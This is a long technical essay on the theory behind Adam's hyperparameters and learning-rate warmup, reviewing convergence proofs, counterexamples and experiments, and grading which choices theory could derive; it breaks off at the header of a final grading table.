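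The premises don't match practice either. Kingma and Ba say that their analysis doesn't cover nonconvex problems. They suggest multiplying β₁ at each step by a number such as 1 − 10⁻⁸, which keeps it almost constant. One term of the bound then contains a factor of 10¹⁶, which makes the guarantee useless for any run of realistic length. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, convergence proofs for methods like Adam still generally need a learning rate that falls over time, for example as 1/√k. Developers of language models do lower the learning rate, but along a cosine or a straight line.

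### The error in the proof

The theorem is also false. At one point the proof has a sum of terms of the form

(wₖ − w*)² · (√v̂ₖ/αₖ − √v̂ₖ₋₁/αₖ₋₁).

Kingma and Ba replaced each squared distance with its largest possible value. This gives a valid upper bound only if the second bracket is never negative, which means the effective learning rate αₖ/√v̂ₖ must never rise. It never rises in SGD or AdaGrad, but it can in Adam, because v̂ falls once a large gradient starts to fade from the average.

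Reddi and colleagues found the mistake and used it to build a counterexample with one parameter x between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss cycles through C, −1 and −1, with C above 2. The slopes in each cycle add up to a positive number, so the best choice is x = −1. They set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²).

With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. Over each cycle, SGD moves x by −3α + α + α = −α, which is the right direction. In Adam, v settles at about 8.2 after the large gradient and at 1.7 and 1.1 after the two small ones, so the three moves are about −1.05α, +0.76α and +0.97α. The large gradient is divided by a number that it has itself inflated, but its effect on v has mostly decayed when the small gradients arrive. As a result, x increases by 0.68α per cycle until it reaches +1, the worst point available.

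Nobody trains a network with a β₂ of 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for every pair of betas with β₁ below √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. This includes the defaults, since β₁ is 0.9 and √0.999 is about 0.9995. Their proof requires a more extreme problem as β₂ approaches 1. For the defaults, it requires a gradient about 43,000 times the usual size once every 43,000 steps.

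Adam can fail even without extreme gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) uses slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1 and shows that for every choice of β₁ and β₂, some small positive δ keeps the average regret from shrinking to zero. But a calculation from the paper's formulas suggests that practitioners needn't worry about this example. With the default betas, δ has to be below about 0.00005, so although Adam still goes to the wrong end of the interval, the two ends are almost equally good. The average regret stays under 0.00004 per step, compared with 0.67 in the example with β₂ = 0.1.

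Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so the effective learning rate can't rise. AMSGrad did better than Adam in their experiments on small image classifiers. A year later, Tran and Le (2019) showed in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that AMSGrad's proof also had a gap, because it treated hyperparameters as equal when they weren't. They supplied a new proof, and other theorists have since improved the guarantee. Even so, Heilman and Mohanty say that Adam still seems to be more popular.

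Adam's history is unusually good evidence about what theory contributed. Adam became a standard optimizer while its theorem was wrong, and it stayed one after theorists offered a version with a better guarantee. Replacing AdaGrad's ever-growing sum with a moving average broke the proof, but it also made the method work well on neural networks. Choosing an optimizer by its convex regret bound would have led to AdaGrad or AMSGrad instead.

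### Choosing the problem before the betas

Adam works in practice even though a bad problem exists for every setting of its betas. Zhang and colleagues point out that each counterexample is built to defeat betas that are already fixed, whereas practitioners start with a problem and tune the betas to it.

Their paper extends *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022). They assume that the loss on every minibatch is smooth and that minibatch gradients don't get too large relative to the full gradient. Let n be the number of minibatches in the dataset. With a learning rate that falls as 1/√k, they prove that Adam converges if β₁ is below √β₂ and

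β₂ ≥ 1 − c(1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵,

where c is an unspecified constant. "Converges" here means that Adam finds points with a small gradient. If the minibatches disagree about where the minimum is, some error remains, and it shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. They also prove that Adam can diverge when β₂ is too small. Heilman and Mohanty found gaps in this second proof, which they consider fixable, and say that it doesn't seem to cover all pairs of betas.

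The theorem gives a reason to prefer a large β₂, since v then changes slowly and the denominator is more predictable. But with 50,000 training images in batches of 128, n is 391 and n⁵ is about 9 × 10¹², so β₂ has to be within roughly a ten-trillionth of 1 unless c is enormous. The default, 0.999, is a thousandth away. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the fifth power is the best possible, so the theorem isn't evidence against 0.999, but 0.999 can't be derived from it either.

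Their experiments make the default look even less special. They tried 2,500 pairs of β₁ and β₂ values on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a large β₂, the final error was low for almost every β₁. When both values were small, the error was about 1.4 times as large.

Theorists have had similar trouble with the constant ε. Several other convergence bounds are proportional to 1/ε, as Zhang and colleagues note, so at the recommended 10⁻⁸ they contain a factor of 100 million. In practice, ε can do more than prevent division by zero. Kingma and Ba noticed that in a convolutional network v̂ almost vanished after a few passes through the data, leaving ε as the larger part of the denominator. Adam then behaves like SGD with momentum and a learning rate of α/ε. GPT-3 was trained with an ε of 10⁻⁸ and Llama 2 with 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times larger.

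### Theories that tie β₁ to β₂

A newer line of theory treats each update as a move in an online game, in which an adversary supplies the gradients. Nguyen (2025), in *How to Set β1, β2 in Adam*, uses a form of regret that gives more weight to recent steps. When β₁ is at most √β₂, the bound contains

√(g_T² + β₂g_T₋₁² + β₂²g_T₋₂² + …).

For a fixed β₁, this bound gets smaller as β₂ falls, so the best β₂ is the lowest the condition allows, which is β₁². When β₁ is at least √β₂, a different bound gets smaller as β₂ rises, and the best choice is again β₁². A β₁ of 0.9 therefore goes with a β₂ of 0.81, and a β₂ of 0.999 goes with a β₁ of about 0.9995, but Adam's defaults combine a β₁ of 0.9 with a β₂ of 0.999.

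The result holds for an oblivious adversary, meaning one that fixes the gradients in advance whatever the optimizer does. Training doesn't meet this condition, because changing β₂ changes the parameters, and the next gradient depends on the parameters. Nguyen gives an example in which the adversary reacts and a β₁ below √β₂ does better. The example shows that the recommendation can fail, but it isn't evidence that real training favours unequal settings, because it gives the optimizer with the lower β₁ losses that shrink much faster. Nguyen adds that even with an oblivious adversary, β₂ = β₁² minimizes the bound and not necessarily the regret.

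There is a simpler argument for equal betas. If β₁ = β₂, then m̂ and v̂ average the gradients and their squares with the same weights. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so |m̂| is at most √v̂ and no parameter moves by more than α in one step. If the betas differ, some sequence of gradients breaks this limit. With the default betas, the largest possible step approaches 7.3α. Equal betas can therefore be derived from the requirement that no step exceed α, but the argument doesn't determine their common value or show that a strict limit makes training faster.

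Here is how far back the averages reach under each proposal, counting 1/(1 − β) steps:

| Setting | β₁ | β₂ | Reach of m | Reach of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingma and Ba's default | 0.9 | 0.999 | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Common for large language models | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| Equal betas | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| β₂ = β₁², starting from 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 steps | 5 steps |
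| β₂ = β₁², starting from 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

Antonio Orvieto and Robert Gower published some of the most extensive experiments on this question in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of these and earlier experiments, training failed when both betas were close to 0 and improved substantially when both were 0.95 or 0.975. In a chart by Orvieto and Gower that Nguyen reprints, one of the best settings for transformers with 160 million parameters at a batch size of 256 paired 0.9 with 0.8, very close to 0.81. Nguyen cites these results as motivation, so they don't count as a prediction of the new theory. They also don't distinguish its recommendation well from equal betas, because both rules keep the two averages within a factor of about two of each other.

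Lee and Lee (2025), in *Greedy Alignment Principle for Optimizer Hyperparameter Selection*, let measurements of the gradients decide. They pick the betas that are expected to lower the loss fastest at the current step, for an update of limited size. Suppose the correlation between gradients k steps apart is ρᵏ. For SGD with momentum, the score of a given β is then proportional to

√(1 − β²)/(1 − βρ).

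Setting its derivative to zero gives β = ρ, so momentum of 0.9 is the right choice only if successive gradients have a correlation of 0.9. This gets the grade "selected once measured", if you accept the aim of making the fastest immediate progress. The weakness of that aim, as with the 1/L learning rate, is that it takes only the next step into account.

In one experiment, the best fixed betas for Adam were 0.8 and 0.999. Choosing the betas during the run gave a lower training loss but practically the same test accuracy, 73.26% compared with 73.20% for the fixed betas.

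### Batch size and the move to 0.95

The usual β₂ has changed since 2014, at least for language models. BERT was trained with 0.999 in 2018, while GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with 0.95. β₁ was 0.9 for all four. Cattaneo and Shigida say that developers lower β₂ partly because a lower value can make training more stable.

Large models usually train on large batches, and several theories connect batch size to β₂. Zhang and colleagues' threshold falls as batches grow, because n shrinks. The square-root scaling rule makes 1 − β₂ proportional to the batch size.

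The proportional rule can be checked against 2024 experiments by Hanlin Zhang and coauthors. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 1,024 and 0.95 at 2,048. Starting from 0.999 at 64, the rule predicts 0.984 at 1,024 and reaches 0.95 at 3,200, which is a good match. At 16,384, however, it predicts 0.74, while the best value was still 0.95, possibly only because the search didn't include lower values.

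By contrast, the n⁵ threshold, read as a scaling rule, implies that 1 − β₂ should grow by a factor of 32⁵, or about 34 million, between batch sizes of 64 and 2,048. It grew by a factor of 50. Zhang and colleagues' theory correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

Cattaneo and Shigida reach a related conclusion from sharpness. An optimizer with moving averages acts partly on old gradients. They approximate it with an optimizer that has no memory but follows a slightly different loss. For SGD with momentum β, this loss is

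f + αβ/(2(1 − β)²) · ‖∇f‖² + αβ/(2(1 − β²)) · σ²/B,

where σ² is again the variance of the gradient across examples and B the batch size. Both additions penalize features that tend to go with sharp regions: a steep slope in one case and disagreement between examples in the other.

With large batches, Adam's memory of past gradients favours sharper regions of the loss. A larger β₂ makes this worse, so β₂ should stay close to β₁. With small batches, minibatch noise reverses the relationship, and a β₂ well above β₁ helps. The switch should happen near the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. Cattaneo and Shigida report that language-model experiments agree with this pattern.

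This theory gives the default ordering its best justification so far, but only for small batches and only if the goal is a flat region rather than the fastest descent. The specific values 0.999 and 0.95 don't follow from it. The theory also came after the practice it explains. GPT-3's developers had chosen 0.95 by 2020, and the paper cites earlier experiments that recommended a larger β₂ for smaller batches.

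### Grading the parts

| Part of Adam | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Square root in the denominator | Selected | The step mustn't depend on the units of the loss, and the rule divides by a power of v̂ |
| Averaging squares instead of other powers | Permitted | AdaMax has the same property |
| Forgetting old gradients | Does not apply | Regret bounds favour a long memory, but they need convex losses |
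| Bias correction | Selected | The averages start at zero and the typical gradient size is steady |
| β₁ = 0.9 | Permitted | A formula exists, but nobody measured its inputs to get 0.9 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | Permitted | Theory favours a larger β₂ for smaller batches without fixing the value |
| ε = 10⁻⁸ | Permitted | Any small positive number prevents division by zero |
| α = 0.001 | Permitted | Theory says how α should change with width or batch size, not where to start |

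A system that kept only its knowledge of numerical mathematics could plausibly rederive the two selected parts on paper. It would need experiments to find the default values, though perhaps not many, because a wide range of betas worked in Zhang and colleagues' sweep.

### Did architectures adapt to Adam?

Francesco Orabona, an optimization researcher, has suggested a different reason why Adam does so well. Researchers usually try a new network architecture with Adam first, and if it trains badly, they change it or abandon it. After years of this, the surviving architectures are the ones that suit Adam. On this view, trying to derive Adam's success from the general properties of loss functions is a mistake, because researchers have in effect selected loss functions that suit Adam.

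The networks in Adam's original paper are a useful first check, since nobody could have selected them for an optimizer that didn't exist yet. On a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, Kingma and Ba found that Adam converged faster than the other optimizers they tested. On a convolutional network, it was only marginally better than SGD with momentum. Adam therefore had some advantage from the start, so selection can't fully explain its success. But its lead is much larger on transformers, which researchers developed with Adam in use, as Orabona would expect. Transformers also differ from those early networks in size and training data, so the larger lead may have other causes.

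A better test would be to generate several hundred architectures at random from standard building blocks and keep all of them, including those that train poorly. You would then tune Adam and SGD equally hard on each of these and on each of a set of popular architectures of similar size. If selection matters, Adam's lead should be smaller on the random networks. If the lead is just as large there, selection isn't needed to explain it.

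Rerunning the selection would be even more convincing. Researchers could run one automated search for architectures that train well with Adam and another, with the same budget and building blocks, for architectures that train well with SGD. They would then train both sets of winners with both optimizers. If Orabona's hypothesis is right, each optimizer should do relatively better on the architectures selected for it. The same experiment could compare two values of β₂ to test whether architectures have also adapted to the default constants.

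That last possibility looks less likely. Researchers who train generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete, often use a β₁ of 0.5, and language-model developers stopped using a β₂ of 0.999 but kept the transformer. If architectures had adapted closely to Adam's original settings, changing those settings should have done more harm.

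## Applying the tests to learning-rate warmup

The oldest convergence theory for SGD dates from 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proved that a noisy iterative method converges if its step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Learning rates proportional to 1/k meet both conditions, and they start at their largest, the opposite of warmup. But changing the first 4,000 rates affects neither condition, so the theorem also permits warmup, along with almost any other start.

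### How warmup entered practice

Kaiming He and colleagues used a simple form of warmup in their 2016 paper on residual networks. For a 110-layer image classifier, they found that a learning rate of 0.1 was slightly too large at the start of training. They trained at 0.01 until the training error fell below 80%, which took about 400 steps, and then raised the rate to 0.1. A network that started at 0.1 took several passes through the data to begin improving but ended up about as accurate.

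In 2017, Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook replaced the jump in learning rate with a gradual increase when they trained an ImageNet classifier in an hour using batches of 8,192 images. The usual rate was 0.1 for a batch of 256, which the linear scaling rule raised to 3.2 for the larger batch. They increased the rate from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five of 90 passes through the data. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) summarizes the reasoning that the scaling rule requires successive gradients to be roughly aligned, and the network changes too fast for that early in training.

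Goyal's group also compared ways of starting training. The ramp reduced the error from 24.84% without warmup to 23.74%, close to the 23.60% they got with small batches. Starting with five passes at a constant low rate, which is closer to He's version, gave 25.88%, worse than no warmup.

Later in 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer with the schedule

α = d^(−1/2) · min(k^(−1/2), k · 4000^(−3/2)),

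where d is the width of the model and k the step number. The rate rises in a straight line for 4,000 steps, then falls as 1/√k. With d = 512, the peak is about 0.0007. They gave no reason for the rise or for the number 4,000.

He et al. adopted warmup after a trial without it failed. Goyal et al. justified it with an informal argument about when another heuristic breaks down, and Vaswani et al. gave no reason for using it. Proofs that warmup speeds up convergence followed in 2025.

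### What numerical analysts already did

The best case for an earlier theoretical origin comes from outside machine learning, because numerical analysts had been making cautious first steps for decades.

Trust-region methods, which go back to Kenneth Levenberg's work in 1944, build a simple model of the function and use it only within a certain radius. A textbook version doubles the radius when the function falls by at least three quarters of the predicted amount and the step reached the edge of the region. It cuts the radius to a quarter of its size when the function falls by less than a quarter of the predicted amount. Starting from a radius of 0.01, seven doublings take it past 1. Similarly, Jorge Nocedal's code for L-BFGS, a popular method that estimates curvature from past gradients, limits its first trial step to length 1 because it has no past gradients yet. From the second iteration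 on, it tries the full step first.

Solvers for differential equations also start with small steps. Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to dw/dt = −∇f(w), with the learning rate as the time step. In their 1987 textbook, Ernst Hairer, Syvert Nørsett and Gerhard Wanner choose a first trial step that moves the solution by about 1% of its size, then limit the factor by which the step can grow each time.

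A system that kept this mathematics would probably start a new problem with small steps. But these methods start small only because nobody knows the right scale yet. Once a practitioner has found that a learning rate of 0.1 works after the first 400 steps, the next run could start at 0.1 if the curvature were the same throughout. People keep using warmup after they know the peak rate, so they need a different reason for it.

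The damped Newton method supplies one. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian H. In 1994 Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski analyzed a version that shortens each step by the factor

1/(1 + λ), where λ = √(∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f).

Far from the minimum, λ may be 9, so the method takes a tenth of the full step. It takes half the full step at λ = 1 and about 91% at λ = 0.1. The early steps are short because the curvature may change a lot over a long step. The rule stays the same no matter how many times you solve the problem.

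This theorem covers steps that start short and lengthen, and it predates neural-network warmup by two decades. It requires convexity, a special limit on how fast curvature changes, and an exact Hessian, which isn't feasible for a large network. It also doesn't produce a ramp fixed in advance. All these older methods adjust the step based on measurements, which minibatch noise makes unreliable. Theory before 2016 could therefore have suggested starting with short steps and lengthening them, but not the schedules that He, Goyal and Vaswani used.

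### A mistaken explanation of Adam's first step

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) explains warmup with an arithmetical mistake. It states that bias correction multiplies v by 1,000 at the first step and so makes the effective learning rate much smaller than intended.

Bias correction does multiply v₁ by 1,000, but v₁ is a thousand times too small before the correction. With a first gradient of 0.02, v₁ is 0.0000004, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives the squared gradient, 0.0004. The first step is therefore exactly α, which also follows from the update formulas Roitman prints a few pages earlier.

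If the first step were much too small, that would be a reason to raise the early learning rate, not to lower it as warmup does.

Roitman also warns that an unusually large first gradient can dominate v and make the early steps erratic. But a large v shrinks the steps. If the first gradient is 10 and the later ones are 1, the tenth step is about 0.47α, compared with α if every gradient were the same.

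### Variance and the size of early updates

Liyuan Liu and colleagues proposed a more careful explanation in 2019. Early in training, Adam's v̂ is estimated from only a few gradients, so the factor 1/√v̂ varies a lot from parameter to parameter and run to run. They argued that this variance is why training fails without warmup. To test this, they spent the first 2,000 steps of a translation task collecting squared gradients without updating the parameters, and training then worked without warmup. They also designed RAdam, a version of Adam that corrects for the variance automatically.

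Jerry Ma and Denis Yarats objected that the size of the early updates matters more than their variance. A calculation from Adam's formulas supports them by showing that a noisy v̂ can't cause huge updates at the beginning. With the default betas, no sequence of gradients can produce an update larger than α at step 1, 1.04α at step 10 or 2.2α at step 100. The limit of about 7.3α becomes possible only much later.

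At a constant learning rate, Adam's early updates can still be about four times larger than its later ones. If successive gradients agree, as they often do at the start, the ratio m̂/√v̂ is close to 1 and every parameter moves by about α. If noise dominates later, the positive and negative gradients in m̂ partly cancel and the typical ratio falls to √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23.

Ma and Yarats also found that plain linear warmup over 2/(1 − β₂) steps, or 2,000 steps with the default β₂ of 0.999, worked about as well as RAdam. RAdam's success therefore doesn't show that variance was the problem. But Ma and Yarats's rule of thumb hasn't carried over well to newer settings. With a β₂ of 0.95, it gives 40 steps, while Roitman recommends 2,000 for the same β₂.

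The variance explanation also can't explain every case where warmup helps. He's and Goyal's groups had already found warmup useful with SGD and momentum, which doesn't use v̂ and so can't have this problem.

Atli Kosson and colleagues (2024) tested whether explicitly limiting the size of parameter updates makes warmup unnecessary, as it should if large updates are the whole problem. According to *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025), this only partly reduced the need for warmup. An update of a given size can be harmless in a flat region of the loss but disastrous in a sharp one.

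### Falling sharpness

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that warmup gradually moves a network out of sharp regions into flatter ones, where larger learning rates are stable. Kalra and Barkeshli tested this on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, with both SGD and Adam.

In one experiment, they trained a fully connected network by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The target learning rate was 32/S₀, where S₀ is the initial sharpness. This is 16 times the initial stability limit of 2/S₀. Training diverged when it started at the full rate. With a 64-step ramp, the learning rate crossed the limit within the first ten steps and the loss spiked, but the sharpness then dropped abruptly and training recovered. The same self-correcting mechanism is behind the edge of stability, but here the rising learning rate triggers it.

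The instability also appeared in full-batch Adam, which has no minibatch noise. The relevant quantity for Adam is the preconditioned sharpness, which measures curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter. It starts high even with large batches. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore disagree with the claim by Liyuan Liu's group that too few samples are the main problem. They got benefits similar to warmup's by changing Adam's initial v to lower the initial preconditioned sharpness.

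Kalra and Barkeshli find that sharpness falls naturally early in training in networks with large initial outputs, while networks with small initial outputs begin in flat regions and grow sharper. They expect warmup to help the first group considerably and the second group much less. They put μP networks and transformers with the standard normalization layers in the second group. The explanation is therefore weak for transformers, where practitioners rely on warmup most.

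Their results also suggest starting warmup at the learning rate where the loss first becomes unstable instead of at zero. You can find this rate with a search. Depending on the target rate, starting there shortens warmup a lot or removes the need for it.

### Revising the smoothness assumption

These experiments explain warmup without proving that it speeds up convergence. A proof needs a premise about curvature, and theorists went through several.

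With a constant L, the safe rate of 1/L is constant too, and the descent lemma gives no reason to start lower.

Under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, the safe learning rate is about 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖), which rises if the gradient shrinks. But Alimisis and colleagues cite several studies in which the gradient norm grew during early training. With L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 0.5, growth in the norm from 4 to 20 would cut the safe rate from 1/4 to 1/12. The assumption that explained gradient clipping can therefore imply that the learning rate should fall early in training, whereas warmup raises it.

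Two groups then replaced the gradient with the loss gap, Δ = f(w) − f\*, where f\* is the lowest possible loss. Alimisis and colleagues assume

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁Δ.

A safe learning rate is now one that rises as the loss falls. The one in their proof is

α = 1/(10H₀ + 20H₁Δ).

If H₀ and H₁ are both 1, the learning rate is 1/170 at a gap of 8, 1/30 at a gap of 1, and close to 1/10 near the minimum. This gives a 17-fold warmup without anyone having to choose its length.

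Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) published a similar premise a few weeks earlier in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, but with Δ raised to a power ρ. They prove that in some cases gradient descent converges faster with warmup than with any non-increasing schedule, by a factor proportional to the number of steps. For SGD, the factor is at most proportional to the square root of the number of steps. They also give examples of small networks that satisfy their condition but violate the usual gradient-based conditions.

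Alimisis and colleagues describe the other paper as concurrent, which suggests that the loss gap is a fairly natural choice for a theorist who wants to explain warmup. The overlap is weaker evidence that someone who had never heard of warmup would make the same choice, because both groups chose the loss gap after the gradient-based premise had failed to produce the known answer.

### How well the new premise holds

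A network with two weights, u and v, and the loss (1 − uv)² illustrates the premise. If both weights start equal and close to zero, they stay equal under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The sharpness S starts at 2 and falls to 1 when uv reaches 1/2, where the loss has dropped from 1 to 0.25. The sharpness then rises to 4 at the minimum. The stability limit 2/S therefore rises from 1 to 2 and then falls to 0.5, which gives a reason for warmup followed by decay even in a network this small.

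Alimisis and colleagues prove that the switch happens at this point and report the same pattern in a language model with 70 million parameters. In that model, the curvature fell during about the first 20% of the total reduction in loss, then rose as the loss kept falling. The premise is therefore informative about the start of training, when people use warmup.

One weakness in their evidence that curvature tracks the loss is that they estimated curvature by dividing the change in the gradient by the length of the step, but used different minibatches for the two gradients. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and gradients clipped to length 1, a step is at most 0.0001 long. If two minibatch gradients differ by 0.1 through noise alone, the estimate is at least 1,000 even where the loss has no curvature. Some of the decline they measured could therefore be a decline in noise. Noise may also explain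 why they found falling curvature in transformers that Kalra and Barkeshli, who measured the sharpness itself, would expect to start flat. Initialization could also be the reason, because Alimisis and colleagues found higher initial curvature when they scaled the starting weights with depth.

The convergence proof needs a second premise too. For nonconvex losses in general, the proven gain from warmup is only a constant factor. The larger gain requires

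∇f(w)ᵀ(w − w\*) ≥ θΔ

for some positive θ, where w\* is the nearest minimum. Tran and colleagues measured a closely related ratio, and for GPT-2 it was negative. Their ratio covered whole runs, so the inequality could still hold during the first few thousand steps, which is all that warmup needs. Nobody in these papers measured that directly.

With the second premise, the improvement is large. For convex losses, the worst-case number of steps at a fixed rate grows almost as the square of the initial loss gap. The bound for the rising rate depends on the distance to the minimum, not on the initial gap. The difference arises because a fixed rate must be small enough for the sharp starting point, which makes it too small for the rest of the run.

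### Warmup followed by decay

Muon, Lion and normalized SGD take steps whose length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues, 2026) derived a schedule for such optimizers, and a short argument leads to the same formula.

Ordinary gradient descent with a rate of one over the curvature K moves a distance of ‖∇f‖/K. An optimizer that discards the gradient's size has to put this distance into the learning rate. Suppose the loss is star-convex, meaning convex along every line to the minimum, and the parameters stay within a distance D of it. Then Δ ≤ ∇f(w)ᵀ(w − w\*) ≤ ‖∇f‖D, so the gradient norm is at least Δ/D. Using this lower limit gives

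α = Δ/(D·K), with K = K₀ + K₁Δ + K_ρΔ^ρ.

The numerator shrinks as training succeeds, which makes the rate decay. The denominator shrinks as well, which makes the rate rise. If K contains only the constant and the linear term, the numerator always wins and the formula gives decay with no warmup. For these optimizers, the premise that Alimisis and colleagues used would therefore fail to explain warmup. A term with ρ greater than 1 makes the denominator shrink faster at first, and the rate rises until the gap reaches

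Δ′ = (K₀/(K_ρ(ρ − 1)))^(1/ρ).

Riabinin and colleagues plot an example with D = 1, K₀ = 0.0001, K₁ = 0, K_ρ = 1,000, ρ = 2 and a gap that shrinks as 1/t, where t is the step number. The peak comes at a gap of √(0.0001/1,000), or about 0.000316, which is step 3,162. Substituting 1/t for the gap turns the schedule into

α(t) = t/(0.0001t² + 1,000).

| Step | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
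| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 3,162 | 1.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |
| 31,620 | 0.31 |

While t is small, the first term of the denominator has little effect and the rate is about t/1,000, so the derivation produces linear warmup from premises that don't include it.

The derivation is fragile, however. If the gap shrinks as 1/√t, the rate rises as √t and peaks at step 10 million. If K_ρ is 10 instead of 1,000, the peak in the original example moves to step 316. The rate still rises in both cases, but the rise isn't always linear and the length of warmup changes.

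The quadratic term has some independent support. Riabinin and colleagues measured how fast the gradient changed along the paths of all three optimizers, using the same minibatch before and after each step so that noise between batches couldn't distort the result. A parabola in the loss gap fitted the measurements well. They explain that a straight line had looked adequate in earlier work because that work covered only the first part of training, where the gap was about 6 or more. A parabola always fits at least as well as a line, but this one was fitted to measured gradients rather than chosen to produce a preferred schedule. They measured curvature along the optimizer's own direction, which can fall while the sharpness rises.

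### What the adaptive schedules were fitted to

Both groups turned their theory into a schedule that practitioners can run, and both had to replace constants that nobody knows.

When the loss f(w) is above a threshold C, Alimisis and colleagues divide the learning rate by f(w)/C. A language model that starts by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. With C = 4, its training starts at 37% of the peak rate, reaches 67% when the loss falls to 6, and gets the full rate at 4. They replaced one tuned number with another, choosing C from 3.5, 4 and 4.5, a range that had worked in earlier trials.

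They compared this schedule with tuned linear warmup on language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and on an image transformer. Both kinds of warmup beat starting at the full rate, and neither clearly beat the other. This supports starting with a lower rate and raising it. It is also evidence that the increase doesn't need to be linear, because a curve that starts at over a third of the peak did about as well as a linear ramp from near zero.

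Riabinin and colleagues needed more from existing practice. They fix ρ at 2 and determine K₀, K₁ and K₂ from three conditions: the peak rate α_max that the user supplies, a starting rate that is usually a hundredth of the peak, and the closest match near the peak to linear warmup with cosine decay. The user also supplies an estimate of the lowest reachable loss. With the first two conditions, the algebra simplifies to

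α_max/α = 1 + 99 · (Δ₀/Δ) · ((Δ − Δ′)/(Δ₀ − Δ′))²,

where Δ₀ is the initial loss gap. No measured curvature is left in this formula. The only unknown is Δ′, the gap at which warmup ends, and the third condition sets it by imitating the conventional schedule.

The fitted constants can also violate the theorem's requirement that K₁ be at least zero. For a hundredfold warmup, the formulas make K₁ negative unless Δ′ is about Δ₀/200 or less. With an initial gap of 7.6, keeping K₁ from going negative would mean continuing warmup until the loss was within 0.04 of its lowest value, which is practically the end of training. After the peak, the algorithm replaces the theoretical decay with a standard one, because the formula's learning rates become tiny and the parabola no longer fits.

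The rule for ending warmup was new. It depends on the loss, so a run that learns slowly gets a longer warmup. With Muon, Lion and normalized SGD on two sizes of Llama-style model, the schedule matched or beat the best warmup length from a manual search, with the clearest advantage at small batch sizes. It also beat the best manual setting on an image transformer, and it kept its advantage when Riabinin and colleagues adapted it to other conventional schedule shapes.

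The estimate of the lowest loss had to be reasonable. In one set of runs, any estimate from 3 to 4 beat manual tuning, while 0 or anything from 5 up did noticeably worse. The best value, 3.2, was close to the loss the model was expected to reach. Someone training a new kind of model wouldn't know that number in advance.

### How long warmup should last

Under the theories so far, warmup should end when the curvature has fallen far enough. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) found that the best warmup length also depends on when training will stop.

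They trained Llama-style models with linear warmup followed by a constant rate. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was enough. At high peak rates, the best warmup grew longer as the run did. Two stable runs could even change places: the one with longer warmup was behind at first and ahead later, after both had reached the same learning rate. When they tuned the peak rate and warmup together for runs of 128,000 steps, the best settings they tried were these:

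| Model size | Peak rate | Warmup steps | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.004 | 30,000 | 23% |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 50,000 | 39% |
| 350 million | 0.004 | 40,000 | 31% |

These warmups are much longer than the 4,000 steps in Vaswani et al. The shortest warmup that avoided failure was often far shorter than the best one, so preventing divergence can't be warmup's only use.

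Their explanation uses a quadratic loss, which has constant curvature. Along a direction of curvature h, each step at learning rate α multiplies the error by 1 − αh. In a steep direction where αh is 1.9 at the peak rate, each step at that rate overshoots, so the loss in that direction falls by only 19% per step. During warmup, αh passes through 1, where a single step removes the error completely. Averaged over a long linear warmup, the loss in that direction falls by about 88% per step.

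In a flat direction, where the peak rate times h is only 0.02, warmup slows progress, so the loss falls by an average of 2% per step instead of 4%. The best warmup length balances the two effects. On a quadratic with curvatures μ and L, making warmup longer for longer runs helps only when the peak rate is above 2/(L + μ), the best constant learning rate.

So warmup can help even when curvature is fixed, if you look at the whole run instead of a single step. But this argument doesn't explain why the low rates should come first. As with the Chebyshev step sizes, the same learning rates in descending order would remove just as much error. Topollai and Choromanska acknowledge that their quadratic analysis doesn't depend on order. They show separately that minibatch sampling can make order matter, and changing curvature can too.

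For practical use, they fit the loss after T steps with W steps of warmup by

L(W, T) = L∞ + Aτ⁻ᵖ + Kτ⁻q(W + w₀)⁻ˢ, where τ = T − W/2.

The A term grows with W because warmup delays progress, and the K term shrinks with W when the run is long compared with the warmup. They fitted a version of this law to the first 32,000 steps, then used it to choose a warmup length for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the loss with the chosen length was 0.0016 higher than with the best length they tested. It was 0.0126 higher with a warmup of 10% of the run and 0.0138 higher with a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps.

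This prediction succeeded using fitted constants, and it shows that warmup length follows a regular pattern. The gains over the 10% rule are small compared with losses of about 3, which may partly reconcile the result with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that extra warmup at a fixed peak rate brought only marginal benefits.

### Grading the parts

| Part of warmup | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
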